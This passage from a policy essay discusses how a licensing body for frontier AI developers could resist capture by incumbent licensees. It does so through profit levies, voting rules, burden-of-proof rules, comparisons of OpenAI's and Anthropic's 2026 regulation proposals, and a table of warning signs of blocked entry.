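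Formal consultations may be less vulnerable than private meetings. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than those from businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry floods regulators with information.

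The study counts citations but doesn't measure their effect on the final rules, and it leaves out reports attached to comments, where companies may put much of their technical material. Still, it suggests that a licensing body could learn a lot from outsiders if it asked for written comments and published them. After years of a monopoly, though, university researchers would have little recent evidence to cite unless they had been given access to the models.

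### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for American regulation in June 2026. Both plans show what leading companies ask for when they support binding rules, though neither was designed for licensing after a monopoly. The table compares OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* with Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
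|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Large frontier developers" and the most capable models, without a figure | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit, and later a government evaluation before public release | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
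| Power to stop a release | None for the evaluator | Several options, including a ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation |
| Later changes | A government centre updates the standards | An agency reviews at least once a year which developers are covered |

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of both companies and of Google DeepMind want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single US-led body to set the standards. They disagree about how much power the government should have over releases.

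Anthropic's thresholds cover only a small number of companies, including Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The new European laboratory would probably be exempt at first because of its small budget. But Provos (2026) points out in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that the spending test could apply to a well-funded challenger before it had any revenue. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. Provos argues that if the law required all of these, their cost would become a barrier to others.

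In an open market, the cost of compliance looks like a modest barrier. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would add 5 per cent to the budget of a developer that spent $1 billion on research. Anthropic also suggests safeguards against favouritism, including the same standards for all models of equal capability and a fast appeal to a court. Provos also objects that Anthropic might later replace the FLOP threshold with a test of capability, which would cover more developers as training became cheaper. That would burden smaller companies, but a model that costs less to train can be just as dangerous.

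OpenAI's plan aims to reduce risk without writing today's industry structure into law. Khan (2026), in a critique also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, replies that this is an assertion until somebody decides where the threshold lies and who pays for compliance. Until then, audits and evaluations could work as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Khan also notes that the government would develop its methods with the companies it measured. Tests built around those companies' models might be a poor fit for a newcomer with a different design.

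After an exclusive phase, neither company's threshold would protect small developers, because the general ban would already bar them from near-frontier training. At the training costs that Abecassis and colleagues project, every serious applicant would also meet Anthropic's spending test. It would matter more who wrote the tests and what happened if a decision came late. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed its deadline. That rule would stop incumbents from keeping rivals out by delaying decisions, but in a licensing scheme it could also admit a developer before its vetting was finished.

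### When the warning may be true

Licensees might oppose a newcomer because they would have trained near-frontier models and seen failures that outsiders had not. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes industries that complain of capture in order to fight regulation, and a rejected applicant would have the same incentive.

The licensing body learns little from an objection if licensees object to most applicants. Suppose one applicant in five is dangerous, and licensees object to all the dangerous ones and to three-fifths of the safe ones. An objection then raises the chance that an applicant is dangerous only from 20 to 29 per cent. If licensees objected to every applicant, the chance would stay at 20 per cent. The licensing body should therefore judge an objection mainly by the evidence behind it.

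One useful check on a licensee's proposed rule is whether it would bind the licensee too. If a licensee wants newcomers to pass a new test for hidden loyalties, it should have to pass the test by the same date, and the licensing body should freeze its ceiling until it does. Exemptions for existing models should count against the proposal. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. This slowdown would have bound Anthropic too, though critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing".

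A rule that applies equally to every developer can still burden its proposer less than the others. A freeze on training leaves the leading company in the lead, and a company that has already built isolated data centres loses little if the law requires them. The licensing body should therefore compare how much the rule would burden each developer. It could also ask a licensee that wanted a year's delay to pay its extra profit for that year into a common fund. If the company still wanted the delay when it had to pay $10 billion, its warning of danger would be more believable. Reporting a danger should not require payment, or a licensee that could not afford it might keep quiet about a real one.

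The timing and content of an objection also help show whether it is sincere. A concern raised a year before anyone applied deserves more trust than one raised the week after. A serious objection should name the danger, the evidence for it and the result that would settle the matter. If a lower ceiling or another inspection would deal with the danger but the licensee still insists on refusal, it may be more worried about competition than about the danger. Support from people with nothing to gain, such as university researchers or inspectors from a state without a licensee, should count for more than agreement among the four licensees.

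### Terms that make blocking harder

Stigler thought it pointless to lecture regulators for serving the industry they regulate, because they would change only when their political support changed. If that is right, license terms that change who gains from a delay in further opening should work better than codes of conduct.

A cap on profits would reduce the licensees' motive to block further opening. If the members imposed an 80 per cent levy on the extra profit, the four licensees would together keep $8 billion a year instead of $40 billion. Licensees could hide some profit from the levy, for instance by overpaying an affiliate for chips. If the other $32 billion went to the states waiting for a licence, they too would lose money when the field opened. The members could instead order lower prices and leave the money with customers, but this would make the business less attractive to newcomers.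 A levy is probably better, as long as the waiting states receive fixed payments that continue after the opening.

Giving votes to states without licensees would weaken the sponsoring states. The rules could require any new restriction to win a majority of the states without licensees as well as a majority of all votes. But licensees with $40 billion at stake could offer 20 governments a $1 billion data centre each and still keep $20 billion. The members could require every government to publish its dealings with licensees, and bar any that had accepted such an offer from the vote. The largest states may also refuse a system in which small states can outvote them. They would be more likely to accept it if it covered only limits on entry and left their voting power on security unchanged.

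A fixed expiry date forces licensees to ask for an extension instead of just defending what they have. Finke notes, however, that some actors may spend money to keep a restriction in place. If only the individual licences expired, all four licensees could keep renewing every two years, and nobody else would get in while the limit stayed at four. The limit on the number of licences therefore needs its own end date.

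The treaty could make further opening even harder to block by adding two places a year automatically unless members with two-thirds of the votes objected. Under Forethought's plan, the US and China would together fall short of two-thirds if China had bought 10 per cent of the equity. But if companies bought all the equity open to them and the rule counted only voting shares, the US alone could block every addition. An objection should therefore also need the support of a majority of the states without licensees.

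Licensees that lost the vote on new places would then try to make the standards too strict for any applicant to meet. To make this harder, the licensing body could judge each applicant by the standards in force on the day it applied. If someone later discovered a new danger, the body could add a requirement, but only one that existing licensees also had to meet.

American trucking shows why the burden of proof matters. Under a 1935 law, existing truckers could qualify on their past service, while new ones had to show a public need, according to the Cato Institute's *Motor Carrier Deregulation*. Reason's *Deregulating Trucking* describes how Karl Weber, a haulier, applied in 1955 to carry limestone and soot ash to New Mexico. He spent two years and $5,000 in legal fees answering protests from established carriers, and the regulator then refused his application. In the late 1970s the regulator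 began to grant most applications without making newcomers prove that existing carriers could not do the job, according to *Rail and Truck Reform* (Regulation, 1983).

AI licensees should likewise have to prove any objection they make. But if the licensing body had to admit every applicant not proven dangerous, it would admit some dangerous ones, because failures that appear once in a thousand runs are hard to demonstrate in advance and objectors would lack access to the applicant's systems. Applicants should therefore have to prove that they meet the published standard, and anyone who thinks the standard is too low should have to prove that. Nobody should have to show that the world needs another developer. A time limit of perhaps 60 days would stop licensees from raising one objection after another.

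A competition authority could review new standards before they took effect. It would ask who had proposed a rule, who would fail it, and whether a rule that cost less to follow would protect people equally well. It should examine every licence, renewal and change of standard, to avoid the loophole in the American nuclear review. Because competition lawyers would be poorly placed to judge technical claims about safety, the authority should be able to send a rule back for better justification but not to cancel it.

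The same authority could attend meetings between licensees. OpenAI wants legal certainty that developers may work together on safety, for example by sharing evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Such cooperation could prevent accidents, but licensees could also use the meetings to agree on standards that suit them all. An official observer and published minutes, with dangerous details removed, would make such agreements harder to reach.

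Limits on lobbying would make it harder for licensees to influence the licensing body's staff. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods before officials can join laboratories, disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels with several kinds of members, and enough in-house experts to check companies' claims. But licensees could get round these limits by funding academics or think tanks, or by asking their home governments to speak for them. A complete ban on contact would be worse, because it could also suppress a true warning. The licensing body should let licensees argue as much as they like, provided it publishes their arguments and who funded the research they cite.

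*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also warns of the opposite danger, a regulator that uses safety reports to spy on companies or punishes those that fall out of political favour. A licensing body completely insulated from its licensees might become that regulator. Anthropic suggests, among other safeguards, a rule that the agency may act only on listed violations. This rule would suit penalties against licensees but would be too rigid for stopping an unforeseen danger.

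### Automatic opening and safety

These terms make opening the default, which is dangerous if the technology becomes less safe. Even well-qualified newcomers add risk. If each site has an independent 5 per cent yearly risk of theft, adding two licensees to the first four raises the chance of at least one theft in a year from 23 to 30 per cent. But if every further opening needs positive agreement, the sponsoring states can withhold theirs for as long as the profits last.

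The members could reduce the conflict by increasing the number of places automatically while still requiring every applicant to pass the security and safety tests. A place would stay empty if nobody passed. The licensing body, but not the licensees, could postpone an increase for six months if it published its evidence of the danger. A second postponement would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of a majority of the states without licensees.

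Existing licensees should also give something up during a postponement. The licensing body could freeze their ceilings and take all their extra profit for the period, so that they gain nothing from a false alarm. The freeze is also reasonable on safety grounds, because if near-frontier training has become too dangerous for a newcomer that meets every standard, it has probably become too dangerous for the first four licensees as well.

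The risk of theft is an exception, because it depends on the number of sites as well as how careful each one is. To limit this risk, the members could replace licensees instead of adding them. There would still be four licensees, and every two years the one with the weakest record would have to compete with the best applicant for its place. This would keep the privilege temporary without adding an active site. But a company that lost its licence might secretly keep its weights, so a forced replacement would carry some of the same risk as a fifth licence.

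The opening could go ahead at a bad time if a danger outlasted the first postponement and the members failed to agree on a second. A rule that prevented this would also let a few states keep the field closed for good. Opening too early is the worse mistake, since nobody can recover stolen weights, while a needless six-month delay costs customers $20 billion in the example. That justifies making the first postponement easy, but not allowing an indefinite one, because the same argument could be made every six months forever.

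### Signs that licensees are blocking entry

Each sign in the table could have an innocent cause, so none proves obstruction, but several together would justify an outside inquiry.

| What to track | Suspicious pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Applications refused | Five refusals in a row, although half of the applicants should pass | The first applicants were weak |
| Time to decision | Longest for applicants that compete most directly with a licensee | Their designs are new and harder to judge |
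| Changes in standards | A new requirement after each application, which every licensee already meets | The application revealed a real gap |
| Staff moves | More assessors come from licensees or leave to join them | Hardly anyone else employs such experts |
| Sources of evidence | Refusals rely almost entirely on licensees' studies | Nobody else has studied these models |
| Share prices | Licensees' shares rise when the rules become stricter | Investors expect fewer accidents |

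If half of all applicants deserved to pass, five refusals in a row would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. After such a run, a second panel should reassess the five applications without seeing the first panel's scores. The share price test would not work for state laboratories, which have no shares to trade.

Delay can defeat an application even if nobody refuses it. If algorithms improve at Ho's tenfold rate, an applicant that waits a year will have to rewrite its plans and perhaps its safety case. The licensing body should publish how long each application has spent with its staff, with the applicant and in answering objections, so that anyone can see whether objections caused most of the delay.

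Somebody other than the licensing body should collect these figures, starting with the first round so that later rounds can be compared with it. The record should include developers that asked about a licence but never applied, and those that withdrew. Developers may stop applying because they expect to be refused, which could make a licensing body that has refused nobody in three years look more generous than it is.
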